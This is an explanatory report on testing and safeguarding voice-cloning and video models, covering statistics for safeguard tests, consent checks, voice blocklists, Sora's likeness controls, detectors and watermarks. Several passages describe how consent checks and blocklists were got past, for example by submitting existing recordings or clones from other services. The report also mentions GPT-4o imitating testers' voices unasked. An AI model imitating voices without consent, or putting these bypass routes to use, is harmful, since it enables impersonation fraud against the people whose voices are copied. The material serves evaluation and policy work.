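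Adding people to a test helps more than adding clips per person, because a model that copies someone's voice well in one sentence will probably do so in every sentence. Suppose testers make 10 clips for each of 100 speakers, and results for the same speaker have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 clips then provide only about as much information as 182 independent clips (1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). Jin and colleagues account for this correlation by resampling whole speakers instead of individual clips when they estimate uncertainty.

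Tests of safeguards raise a different problem, because the testers hope to see no successful impersonations. Suppose they make 300 independent attempts to clone a voice without consent and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers can be reasonably confident that the rate is below about 1%. But they can't rule out a rate of, say, 0.5%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the success rate after *n* attempts without a success is about 3/*n*, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 attempts.

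By the same rule, 30 attempts without a successful impersonation would still be consistent with a success rate of nearly 10%, so OpenAI's finding on GPT-Live is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Microsoft's statement that "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible" with MAI-Voice-2 is stronger than any number of failed attempts could support.

Even a rate of 1% may be too high. Someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a service that received a million such attempts would produce 10,000 unauthorized clones. The calculation also assumes that the test attempts are independent and resemble those of real attackers. Three hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to a single test, and they reveal little about untested tricks.

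### From results to release decisions

Developers should decide how they will respond to each possible result before they see any, because it is tempting to loosen a limit after a finished model fails to meet it. The following table is a synthesis that shows one way to do this. Each developer would have to set numbers for words such as "rarely" and "few".

| Safeguards off | Safeguards on | Possible decision |
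|---|---|---|
| Clones rarely pass any check, even after fine-tuning | Not decisive | Release, with open weights if desired |
| Clones pass about as often as those from free tools | Few attempts succeed | Offer cloning with consent checks; open the weights only if the model is no easier to misuse than free tools |
| Clones pass clearly more often than those from free tools | Few attempts succeed | Offer cloning with consent checks; withhold the weights |
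| Clones often pass | Many attempts succeed | Delay cloning; offer preset voices if the model keeps to them |
| The range is too wide to tell | Any result | Test more, or act on the worse end of the range |

The second column doesn't apply to an open-weights release because, as Google DeepMind notes, releasing the weights may allow people to remove any safeguards. The developer must judge such a release by what the model can do without safeguards, including after fine-tuning on a target speaker. The developer also can't take the weights back if a later test shows that its judgment was wrong, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence than for a hosted product.

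A developer can also release a model in stages. Google DeepMind considers the scope of a deployment in its decisions, since a small private release may pose much less risk than a public one. Starting with a few hundred vetted customers would give the developer a chance to see how people try to get around the consent checks before millions can try.

The four measures may disagree. If listeners accept a model's clones but verification systems reject most of them, the model threatens families more than banks, and a stricter bank threshold would not protect families. The release decision should be based on the most worrying result for a realistic use, not on an average. If detectors easily catch a model that fools nearly every listener, an average could make the model look safe, even though most people answer the phone without a detector.

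### Who should check the results

The developer's own staff have to do some of the testing, since they can remove the safeguards and know how the model works, but they also have an interest in releasing it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review of that policy, objects that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The objection is stronger for impersonation, because the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't commit either company to testing for it.

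Outsiders can test access without the developer's help. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* describes one such test of products already on sale. But this kind of test comes after release, and it can't show what a model would do without its safeguards. To find that out before release, an outside evaluator needs access to the unrestricted model, under strict security.

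The evaluator should bring its own volunteers and keep their recordings secret, so that the developer can't adjust the model or the safeguards to those voices. A public institute would be a better evaluator than a company that sells cloning or detection. Banks and telephone companies could run the clips through their own systems and report the error rates without revealing their thresholds.

Some details should stay private. Tang and Groh point out that knowing which clones listeners accept could help someone make fraudulent calls more convincing. They released their benchmark but no guidance on how to make clones that more listeners accept. A developer could likewise publish the number of speakers and attempts and the acceptance and error rates with their margins of error, but share successful methods of getting past the safeguards only with the people who need to fix those safeguards.

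The results also go out of date. Google DeepMind reassesses a new version of a model when its capabilities have increased enough to undermine the original case for release. For voice cloning, a developer should repeat at least part of the test when it adds a language, lets the model work from a shorter recording, introduces live conversion or relaxes a consent check. It should also periodically rerun the comparison with free tools, even if its own model hasn't changed, because those tools change too.

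## Preset voices, output classifiers and consent checks

When a company runs a voice model on its own computers, every request passes through its systems. The company can vet the customer, inspect the recording that the customer uploads, and check the speech that the model produces. Each of these gates has its own weak points:

| Gate | What the company checks | When | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
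| Preset voices with an output classifier | Whether the speech matches the approved voice | While the model is speaking | The classifier misses a change of voice or reacts too late |
| Customer approval | Who wants to clone voices | Before granting access | An approved customer breaks the rules |
| Spoken consent | Whether the speaker has agreed aloud | Before making the clone | The consent recording isn't genuine |
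| Blocked voices | Whether the voice resembles one on a list | Usually before making the clone | The person isn't on the list, or the comparison misses the likeness |
| Text filter | Whether the words resemble a known scam | Before producing speech | The harmful words look ordinary |

### Keeping GPT-4o to its approved voices

In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice mode based on GPT-4o, a model that takes in speech and produces speech directly. The user's own speech gives such a model a reference recording in every conversation. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes rare cases during testing in which the model imitated the user's voice without being asked. In one, it exclaimed "No!" and then continued in a voice similar to the tester's.

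OpenAI linked some of these cases to short, often inaudible messages that users sent by accident when they coughed or talked hands-free in a noisy car. This may have happened because the model sometimes predicted the user's next turn instead of its own. VALL-E clones voices in much the same way, by continuing a recording.

OpenAI trained the model on example answers in a few preset voices, which it had created with voice actors. This made other voices less likely, but the model could still produce them. OpenAI therefore added a separate classifier that compared the speech with the chosen preset voice while the model was talking and cut off the output if the voice didn't match.

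The classifier only has to compare the output with the approved voice, so it can protect a private person as well as a celebrity. But it needs some speech to compare, so a listener may hear a moment of the wrong voice before the output stops.

### What the classifier's scores mean

OpenAI reported that the system caught 100% of "meaningful deviations" from the chosen voice. The test material included speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. OpenAI also published scores for whole conversations:

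| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

Recall is the share of conversations with an unapproved voice that the classifier stopped. Precision is the share of stopped conversations that contained an unapproved voice, so about 4 of every 100 stopped conversations in the English test were false alarms.

Precision depends on how common unapproved voices are in the test. Suppose OpenAI tested 1,000 conversations with an unapproved voice and 1,000 without. A precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier stopped all of the first group and about 42 of the second, a false alarm rate of 4.2%. At that rate, if unapproved voices were as rare in real conversations as spoofed calls are at a bank, nearly all interruptions would be false alarms. If OpenAI instead measured precision on a realistic mix of conversations, false alarms would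 be very rare. OpenAI doesn't report the mix in the system card, so readers can't tell how often the classifier interrupted ordinary users.

The card's discussion of the classifier doesn't give the number of test conversations either, and a classifier that misses some deviations can still get a perfect score on a small test. It also doesn't define how different a voice must be to count as a "meaningful" deviation. Other preset voices were probably easy to catch, because they come from different actors. Imitations of the user are harder to catch and more important, but the card gives no separate result for them.

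OpenAI acknowledges that the system may cut off more conversations than necessary in languages other than English. The precision of 0.95 is for roughly the 20 most widely spoken languages combined, so precision could be much lower in one of them. Data from OpenAI's outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had already shown that the classifier's performance varied by language.

### From trusted partners to eligible customers

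Preset voices also prevent people with a good reason to clone a voice from doing so. OpenAI has relied on restricted access for these people. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes a text-to-speech model that copies a voice from a 15-second recording and its transcript, without fine-tuning.

OpenAI began developing Voice Engine in late 2022 but at first used it publicly only for preset voices. The model powered ChatGPT's voice mode from September 2023 and a service for developers from November 2023. The developer service offered six voices, each based on a 15-second recording by a professional actor. The model could also copy other people's voices, but neither product let users request this.

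In March 2024 OpenAI let a small group of trusted partners create custom voices. The partners had to get the original speaker's explicit approval and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored its use. It relied on the partners to follow the consent rule, and compliance is easier to supervise with a handful of organisations than with thousands of customers.

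OpenAI later announced that more customers could use custom voices, though they still had to be "eligible" (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*). In its current developer guide, OpenAI tells interested customers to contact its sales team. An approved organisation can create up to 20 voices, each from a recording of 60 seconds or less.

The customer has to upload a consent recording and a reference recording. In the consent recording, the speaker reads a fixed phrase, available in 16 languages, saying that they own the voice and agree to OpenAI making a synthetic version of it. OpenAI rejects the consent recording if the words differ from the script, and rejects the reference recording if it comes from a different speaker. An outsider with a stolen recording would therefore have to become an approved customer and produce a matching consent statement.

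### Voices made from a description

OpenAI also offers custom voices that need neither approval nor a consent recording. Any API customer can describe a voice in words, such as a calm adult with an American accent and a mid-range pitch, and use the result with GPT-Live. An organisation can create up to 100 such voices. OpenAI's *Create voice* lists a voice-creation model dated October 8, 2026, among the options.

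The looser rules make sense because a description like this fits many people, while a recording identifies one person. OpenAI tells customers not to ask for a voice that imitates a named person, a public figure or a fictional character, and doesn't allow children's voices. It also warns that the voices may not be unique, so one could resemble a real person by chance or because a user kept adjusting the description. The guide doesn't mention a check for this or report how closely a user could match a real voice. OpenAI could measure this by having testers try to match the voices of volunteers.

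A consent check also wouldn't prevent someone from using a generic voice when the fraud doesn't require copying a particular person's voice, as with the supposed lawyer in the New York case.

### What spoken consent can establish

Other providers use similar checks. xAI's *Custom Voices* describes a two-stage check. The speaker first reads a phrase aloud while a speech recognizer confirms the words. The system then compares speaker embeddings from the phrase and the full recording to confirm that both come from the same person. Microsoft's "personal voice" service also requires recorded consent but can take it from an audio file the customer has already stored. A stored file is weaker evidence of the speaker's presence than a live reading.

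xAI says that users can't clone someone else's voice or use a pre-existing recording, but it gives no test results. Its developer documentation also describes a way to create voices from a clip of up to 120 seconds through its programming interface, which only enterprise customers can use. The claim about pre-existing recordings may therefore apply only to voices that people record in xAI's own console. According to the guide to xAI's *Custom Voices*, the service is available only in the United States, and not in Illinois.

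If everyone has to read the same consent phrase, someone could reuse a genuine recording of it without the speaker's knowledge. Using a new phrase for each attempt prevents this, because an old recording is very unlikely to contain it, but it doesn't prevent someone from submitting synthetic speech.

Matching the two recordings doesn't solve that problem either, because verification systems often accept clones. Someone can therefore pass one provider's consent check using a clone from another provider that doesn't ask for consent.

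A provider can reduce this risk by running a spoofing detector on the consent recording. The provider can set a stricter threshold than a bank could for its phone calls, because a wrongly rejected speaker usually only has to record the phrase again. It can also require a clean recording, which avoids the telephone compression that makes detection harder. The detector may still miss clones from unfamiliar generators.

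Even genuine consent covers only the creation of the voice, not everything the customer later makes it say. Social Media Today asks what happens to an employee's cloned voice after they leave the company. OpenAI allows customers to use one consent recording for several voices of the same person. Its guide says voices can be revoked, but doesn't explain how a speaker who isn't the account holder could arrange this. A stronger system would let speakers see which copies of their voice exist and withdraw consent directly.

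### Blocked voices

A list of blocked voices does not require a consent recording from anyone. ElevenLabs introduced one after someone used its product to imitate President Biden in robocalls in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible, and that its website at the time allowed some clones of public figures. ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* describes the later safeguard, which detects and blocks clones of prominent public figures. According to the company's update on election safeguards, the list covers hundreds of politicians and celebrities.

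The block hasn't always worked. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reported that the service still produced a clone of Biden's voice after the policy took effect. ElevenLabs says it has since expanded the safeguard, so the test doesn't show how well the current version works.

A longer list protects more people but also blocks more innocent users. Suppose a company blocks 500 voices and sets its comparison so that an unrelated person matches a given blocked voice once in 10,000 attempts, the rate Hong and colleagues chose for their verification system. If the matches are independent, about 5% of innocent users would match at least one blocked voice (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). With 5,000 blocked voices, 39% would. The company could require a closer match, but it would then miss more clones of the people on the list.

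For this reason, a list of blocked voices suits a limited number of people whose cloned voices could mislead millions. It does little to protect someone like the daughter in the Martinez case, because no company would have had a reason to list her voice.

### Outside tests of cloning products

Consumer Reports published the best-known outside test in March 2025. Brookman (2025) explains in *Statement of Justin Brookman* that the researchers chose six free or cheap products with a range of safeguards and tried to clone an employee's voice from public recordings. Four of the products required users only to tick a box, as Arshad also reported.

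The other two services, Resemble AI and Descript, had stronger checks, but only Descript's held up reasonably well. According to NBC Miami, Resemble AI required users to record in real time, which the researchers easily got past with an existing recording. Descript required a specific consent statement, which was hard to fake without a voice clone from another service.

Descript was weaker at identifying its customers. It was one of four companies that required only a name, an email address, or both to open an account. A consent check makes an unauthorized clone harder to create, and verified customer details make it easier to trace whoever created one. Consumer Reports recommended that companies use a unique script to confirm consent and require a credit card as a basic identity check. It also recommended that they block phrases common in scams and offer a tool that recognizes audio made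 with their products.

The test shows that an ordinary user could get past most of the safeguards, but it wasn't designed to measure how often such attempts succeed. Companies may also have changed their products since.

A newer test suggests that at least one of them, Speechify, changed too little. In 2025 it only required users to tick a box. By July 2026 it also displayed a script for the speaker to read. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, helped prepare, alleges that Speechify didn't check the words spoken and that users could skip the step.

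The complaint says the testers cloned a private person and a public figure without any consent check. They made a clone of Biden's voice repeat the message from the 2024 robocalls. They also had Speechify's voices read well-known scam scripts, including a boss's request for gift cards and a grandchild's plea for bail money. These allegations come from an advocacy group that wants regulators to act, and no regulator or court had ruled on them when the group published the complaint.

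A text filter might have stopped some of those scripts. But an audiobook could also include a frightened grandchild asking for help, and scammers can reword their scripts. Filters are therefore more useful for catching mass-produced scams than for deciding whether a single sentence is fraudulent.

Companies hold much better evidence than outsiders can collect. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED to ask for some of it. In her letter to ElevenLabs, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she asked how many attempts to clone blocked voices the company had detected, how many it had stopped in real time, and what percentage its safeguard catches. She also asked how many clones made without consent it had discovered only after they were created. Answers would be more informative than a description of the safeguards, although a company can't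 count attempts it never noticed.

### What the gates cost legitimate users

People who are losing their speech have perhaps the strongest claim to voice cloning, because it can preserve a voice they can't replace. A report carried by techyes lists Livox, which makes a communication app, and the health system Lifespan among Voice Engine's early partners. xAI also advertises its service for people who have lost the ability to speak.

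xAI's consent check requires the speaker to read a phrase aloud, and the company says that users can't clone a voice from an old recording. Someone who has already lost their speech therefore couldn't clone their voice this way, and someone who expects to lose it would have to record themselves while they can still speak.

People who can still speak a little may also fail a consent check. OpenAI rejects any departure from its consent phrase, so a willing speaker could be rejected if a speech recognizer transcribes their impaired speech incorrectly. If the reference recording was made before the illness, the person's current voice may not match it.

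Providers could handle such cases by having a person review medical documents or a statement from the patient's clinician. This would be slow and expensive for millions of users, but relatively few would need it. Consumer Reports has suggested that companies consider supervising voice cloning in general instead of offering it as a do-it-yourself product.

Dubbing raises fewer difficulties when the speaker is alive and willing. An actor can record a consent phrase in less than a minute, and a film studio can pass a customer check. These checks are harder to meet for a documentary with dozens of interviewees, or one that uses old footage of people who have died. A rule that accepts consent only from the speaker would prevent dubbing people who have died, even if their families agreed.

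Consent checks conflict with satire because the people it mocks seldom agree to take part. A list of blocked voices is even more restrictive, since it covers the politicians and celebrities whom satirists most often imitate. The same cloned voice can be satire on a comedy programme and deception in a robocall, so checking the voice alone can't separate the two.

Satirists who can't use a cloning service can still hire a human impressionist to mimic a politician. The restriction does harm them, especially those who can't afford a performer, but the harm seems smaller than it is for patients who have no other way to speak in their own voice. This is a reason to make exceptions for patients before making them for satire.

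### Laws that bind tool makers

US law has mostly targeted people who misuse cloned voices. After the Biden robocalls, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls (Roth, *The FCC bans robocalls with AI-generated voices*). The man behind the calls faced criminal charges and a $6 million fine. Such penalties deter callers the authorities can identify and reach, but they don't require voice-cloning companies to check consent.

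Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act protects people against strangers who clone their voices and profit from it, according to Public Citizen, an American advocacy group. The act also covers anyone who supplies a tool whose primary purpose is to produce an identifiable person's voice or likeness without authorization. A company that sells general-purpose cloning could argue that its tool's primary purpose is authorized copying, even if some customers misuse it. The complaint against Speechify relies partly on this act and partly on digital forgery laws in Pennsylvania and Washington State.

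The federal NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the United States a right to control digital copies of their voice and appearance. According to Donaldson (2026), it would make individuals and companies liable for producing or distributing an unauthorized copy. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026, and sent it to the full Senate.

A cloning company's liability depends largely on who "produces" a clone when a customer uploads the recording and the company's model generates the speech. A related dispute concerns Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for content other people provide. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Speechify can't rely on this protection because its system creates the speech rather than just hosting it.

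The Office of Rep. Salazar says that the 2026 version of the bill also adds protections for free speech and exempts libraries, archives and research institutions. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt still raised free-speech concerns before the committee vote, while Senator Alex Padilla raised concerns about the duties the bill places on online platforms.

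The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has a rule against impersonating government officials and businesses. A proposed extension would cover the impersonation of individuals and, according to Consumer Reports, make companies liable if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use their products for such impersonation in commerce. Work on the extension later stalled, and Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes a petition asking the agency to resume it.

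The FTC can also act under its general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. The Speechify complaint alleges that the lack of identity checks is unfair, and that the script is deceptive because people would assume the company checks what the speaker reads. To prove unfairness, the FTC has to show substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the benefits. The value of cloning to patients and film-makers would therefore count in a company's favour, but it would be a weak defence if a simple consent check could prevent much of the harm without excluding these users.

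State and federal rules may also conflict. Piracy Monitor writes that the NO FAKES Act would override future state laws on digital replicas. Public Citizen has warned the Senate against a broader override of state AI laws, which could remove protections such as Tennessee's.

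## Faces and video: likeness controls

A voice-cloning company can compare a customer's recording with a spoken consent statement. Consent is harder to check for video, because a model may need only a photograph of the person or their name.

Many people who have never published a recording of their voice have a photograph on an employer's website or a social network. A video model can use the photograph much as a voice-cloning model uses a reference recording, and animate the face to fit a written description. A single picture shows one angle and one expression, so the model has to infer the person's profile, teeth and smile. A relative might notice errors that a stranger wouldn't.

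If the person in a video speaks, the voice also has to match the face. To impersonate a private person, someone usually needs a recording of their voice as well as a photograph. For a public figure, the model may have learned both the face and the voice from videos in its training data, so a name in the prompt can be enough to produce them.

A video model can sometimes imitate a person's voice from a photograph alone. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) describes a test by Pan Tianhong, founder of the Chinese tech outlet MediaStorm. He gave the video model Seedance 2.0 a photograph of his face without any recording of his voice, and it produced a voice nearly identical to his own. A face doesn't reveal a voice that precisely, so the model had probably learned from his published videos which voice belonged to the face. If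 so, it would fail to reproduce the voice of someone with no videos online. A developer could check this by comparing the results for photographs of public figures with those for photographs of private volunteers.

### How Sora 2 restricted likenesses

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with matching sound, on September 30, 2025, along with an invitation-only app for making and sharing videos. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), at launch the company didn't allow users to generate public figures from text, and it blocked videos of other real people unless they had opted in. It also restricted all video uploads and any uploads of photographs that showed realistic people.

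Automatic checks enforced these rules at two points. Classifiers screened the prompt and could stop a request before the video model generated anything. Other checks then examined the finished video's frames and a transcript of its audio to catch what the prompt check had missed. These later checks included a model that OpenAI had trained to reason about its content policies.

The upload limits mattered most for private people, who wouldn't be on a list of blocked names and faces. A model is unlikely to know a private person's face unless a user uploads a picture.

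People could appear in videos through a feature called "cameo", which OpenAI later renamed "characters". They recorded themselves speaking and showed their face from several angles. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), they could then keep the likeness to themselves, share it with friends or open it to every user. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) says they could also withdraw access at any time and see every video that included them, including drafts made by other users.

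Like spoken consent for a cloned voice, this system depends on the right person making the recording. Ostrovsky reports in *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (2025) that Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, got past the check within 24 hours for every public figure it tried to imitate.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested its checks with thousands of adversarial prompts it had collected from red teamers' attempts to produce forbidden content. It turned the prompts into videos using a version of Sora 2 without refusals, so that refusals couldn't mask weaknesses in the checks. It then graded the videos and measured how many of the unsafe ones its production checks blocked and how many of the harmless ones they let through.

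| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Adult sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Adult sexual content without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

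For sexual content, the checks missed fewer violating videos and blocked fewer harmless ones when the videos used a real person's likeness. A stricter threshold alone can't explain this, because it would have blocked more harmless videos. OpenAI's extra classifiers for videos of real people may have helped, or the test videos may have been easier to classify.

Even so, the checks on finished videos missed 16 of every 1,000 unsafe videos with a likeness. The share of requests that succeeded in the real product may have been lower, because these scores leave out the prompt check. The system card doesn't give the number of videos in each category, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

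The table has no score for impersonation. A sexual video can harm the person it shows even if every viewer knows it is fake. A fake video of a chief executive asking for a payment may contain nothing that a classifier for nudity, violence or hate would catch. OpenAI says it also had classifiers for some fraudulent uses and that red teamers tested the likeness rules, but it gives no results for either.

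Impersonation is harder to score than nudity because the frames don't show whether the person agreed to appear. OpenAI notes that some deceptive content depends heavily on context and is hard for classifiers to detect. But it could have published a simpler statistic, the share of attempts in which testers generated a recognizable public figure despite the ban.

### Living people after the launch

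The ban on public figures soon failed in at least one prominent case. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that users generated videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who hadn't opted in, and that he alerted the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. In a joint statement of October 20, reprinted in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025), OpenAI expressed regret for "unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI published no failure rate from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how common such videos were or how much the new safeguards helped.

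People who had opted in also had problems. Willison, in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, quotes the journalist Katie Notopoulos, who had let anyone use her likeness. A stranger made a video in which she appeared pregnant. Such a video is harmless in most contexts, but she recognized this one as fetish content because his profile contained only videos of pregnant women. Willison doubts that any classifier could protect people from this, given how many fetishes there are.

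Public Citizen described the same problem in a letter about Sora, listing several kinds of non-nude fetish video that users had made of women who had opted in. J.B. Branch, who wrote the letter, told Fortune (2025) that women were being harassed in ways that OpenAI's block on nudity didn't prevent. These individual cases and an advocacy group's account don't show how often this happened, but they do show that agreeing to the use of a likeness is different from agreeing to a particular video. The person shown could delete a video afterwards, but someone might already have copied it.

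*Creating with Sora safely* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a stricter setting that OpenAI later offered. It limited major changes to a person's appearance and depictions of them in embarrassing situations. This addressed Notopoulos's complaint more directly than a nudity filter, but people had to turn it on. It would have been safer to make it the default for any likeness that strangers could use.

A stricter default disadvantages people who want to appear in absurd videos. Rosenberg's *Forgiveness Before Permission* gives the example of the boxer and influencer Jake Paul, who let the public use his likeness. By Paul's account, the resulting videos had more than a billion views in six days. He was also an investor in OpenAI, so his enthusiasm is weak evidence of how other people would feel.

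### Deceased people

The launch rules treated the dead differently from the living. Users made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Malcolm X and many others without permission. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) describes fake footage of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a shop and fleeing the police. After King's estate complained, OpenAI blocked videos of him. The daughter of the actor Robin Williams publicly asked people to stop sending her videos of her father.

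OpenAI defended depictions of historical figures on free-speech grounds but said that estates should have the final say. So it required living people to opt in before they could be depicted, but allowed depictions of dead people until a representative objected. Rosenberg criticizes this policy for making estates search the internet for misuse and request its removal, when OpenAI could have prevented the misuse.

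An opt-in rule for the dead would protect families better, but it could also give heirs a veto over satire and historical drama. A playwright doesn't always need an estate's approval to put a historical figure on stage, and it isn't obvious that a film-maker using a video model should. The case for stricter rules is that viewers know an actor playing Martin Luther King Jr. isn't him, whereas a realistic clip can pass as archive footage once someone reposts it without context. A developer could therefore allow clearly stylized depictions and require permission for realistic ones.

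The rules on using a dead person's likeness vary by state. In California, heirs control the use of a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death. A well-organized estate can also object more easily than the family of someone who was briefly in the news.

### Looser upload rules, then closure

By March 23, 2026, OpenAI allowed users to make videos from photographs of family and friends if they attested that everyone pictured had consented. OpenAI applied stricter content rules to these videos than to those made with the characters feature, and always added a watermark when users shared them.

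The change weakened the protection for private people. At launch, a user could animate a colleague's face only if the colleague recorded a likeness. Under the new rules, a photograph and a false statement could be enough. Consumer Reports had found the same weakness in four voice-cloning products. The stricter content rules could limit what a dishonest user did with the face, but a video can deceive someone without being violent or sexual.

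OpenAI announced the end of Sora the next day. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on fewer products, so the closure isn't evidence that OpenAI judged the safeguards inadequate. The app and website closed on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives September 24 as the date developers' access ends.

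Sora may return under another company. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information that OpenAI was in talks in October to hand Sora to a startup that makes film-production tools. The two sides hadn't settled the terms, and it was unclear whether the startup would get the model's weights. If it did, it would need to rebuild or license much of the likeness protection, because OpenAI's prompt and output checks were separate from the model.

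### Restrictions at ByteDance, Google and xAI

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, tightened its rules after Pan's test. Its Chinese platform Jimeng stopped accepting realistic photographs or videos of people as references. Users who wanted a digital avatar of themselves had to record their face and voice live. When ByteDance began releasing Seedance 2.0 abroad in March, it blocked uploads that contained real faces, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026).

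A ban on uploading faces is easier to enforce than a consent rule, because the software only has to detect a real face, not identify the person or check whether they agreed. But it doesn't stop users from describing a celebrity the model can already depict. In February, a Seedance video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt drew protests from Hollywood. The Next Web mentions later tests in which carefully worded prompts still produced characters that resembled real people, though it gives no success rate.

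Google's video model Gemini Omni Flash, introduced in May 2026, can change what a person says in an existing video. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) says the company is restricting this capability while it studies how to offer it responsibly. The caution makes sense because an edited recording already has the right face, room and gestures, so only the speech and mouth movements have to be convincing. The model card contains no scores for impersonation or misuse of likenesses.

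Google does let people create avatars of themselves, but they have to record themselves and speak a series of numbers, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026). Luk (2026) says in *Create, edit and star in videos with two Google Vids updates* that each avatar in Google's video editor is limited to the account holder's own likeness and to adults. This avoids the problem Notopoulos had, since strangers can't use the avatar.

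Google lets people complain when someone else generates their likeness with the Gemini app, but only if they are adults with a personal Google account in a region where the company offers selfie verification. The identity check prevents false complaints but also excludes some victims.

xAI's chatbot Grok shows what can happen when a company lets users edit photographs of real people with few restrictions. Users of the social network X could ask it to undress someone in a picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to a report carried by SpaceDaily. In January 2026 X announced restrictions to prevent such edits, as Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, describes. Tests of whether viewers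 can tell a fake from a real picture would have missed this harm, because most of it didn't depend on deceiving anyone.

### Detecting fake faces and video

Like voice detectors, image and video detectors lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. Older test collections consist largely of face swaps, in which software puts one person's face into real footage of another. *DF26* (2026) instead contains videos of public speaking that seven current generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and xAI's Grok Imagine, produced from scratch. A detector that has learned to look for a join between the face and the rest of the picture won't find one in these videos. *DF26* notes that detectors with strong results on older collections often fail on videos from new generators.

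*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports results for seven detectors on fake videos of crises. On earlier public collections, their AUCs ranged from 67.6% to 98.6% (guessing would give 50%). The table shows the range of their average results across the new generators. For the last column, the researchers set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of genuine videos.

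| Source of the fakes | Average AUC | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source generators | 50.9% to 57.3% | 6.0% to 7.5% |
| Closed-source generators | 43.9% to 54.0% | 2.8% to 6.4% |

On average, the detectors did little better than flagging videos at random, which would catch 5% of the fakes. One detector may have performed well, though, and videos of crises don't always show a face closely enough for a detector to examine.

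Some detectors also rely partly on watermarks, which a forger can remove. *RobustSora* (2025) tested ten models on videos from Sora 2 and other generators. Removing the watermarks lowered the models' accuracy on fakes by 5 to 8 percentage points.

Results on material from social media are similar. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarizes several such tests. One used Deepfake-Eval-2024, which includes images and video as well as the audio that defeated older voice detectors. Open-source detectors lost about half their AUC on it, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. In another test, simple reductions in picture quality defeated most open-source detectors, which is a serious weakness because messaging apps and social networks routinely compress what people send.

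People can't be expected to make up for these failures by looking more closely. An investigator at the security firm GetReal told Fast Company Middle East that the visual inconsistencies her team once taught people to look for are disappearing with each new model. Reality Defender said fakes had fooled all of its researchers. Both companies sell detection, so they benefit from such warnings, and neither gave an error rate in its statement.

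These tests use finished clips, so they don't show how well a detector would work on a live video call like those in the New York case. A live face swap has to keep up with the caller's movements, which may leave more visible errors, but the call's compression may hide them.

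## Watermarks and models with open weights

A developer's consent checks and output filters run on its own computers. Once a customer has downloaded an audio clip, or a programmer has downloaded the model, only safeguards contained in the file can still work. For audio, the main one is a watermark, a signal that people can't hear but a matching detector can find.

### How an audio watermark works

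In a simple design, the developer keeps a secret list of plus and minus signs, one for each of the 16,000 numbers in a second of sound. After the model generates a clip, a program slightly raises each number matched with a plus and slightly lowers each number matched with a minus. To test a clip, a detector with the same list flips the sign of every number matched with a minus and averages the results. In unmarked speech, the average is close to zero because positive and negative values nearly cancel out. The watermark's changes all become positive after the flip, so they raise the average of a marked clip above zero.

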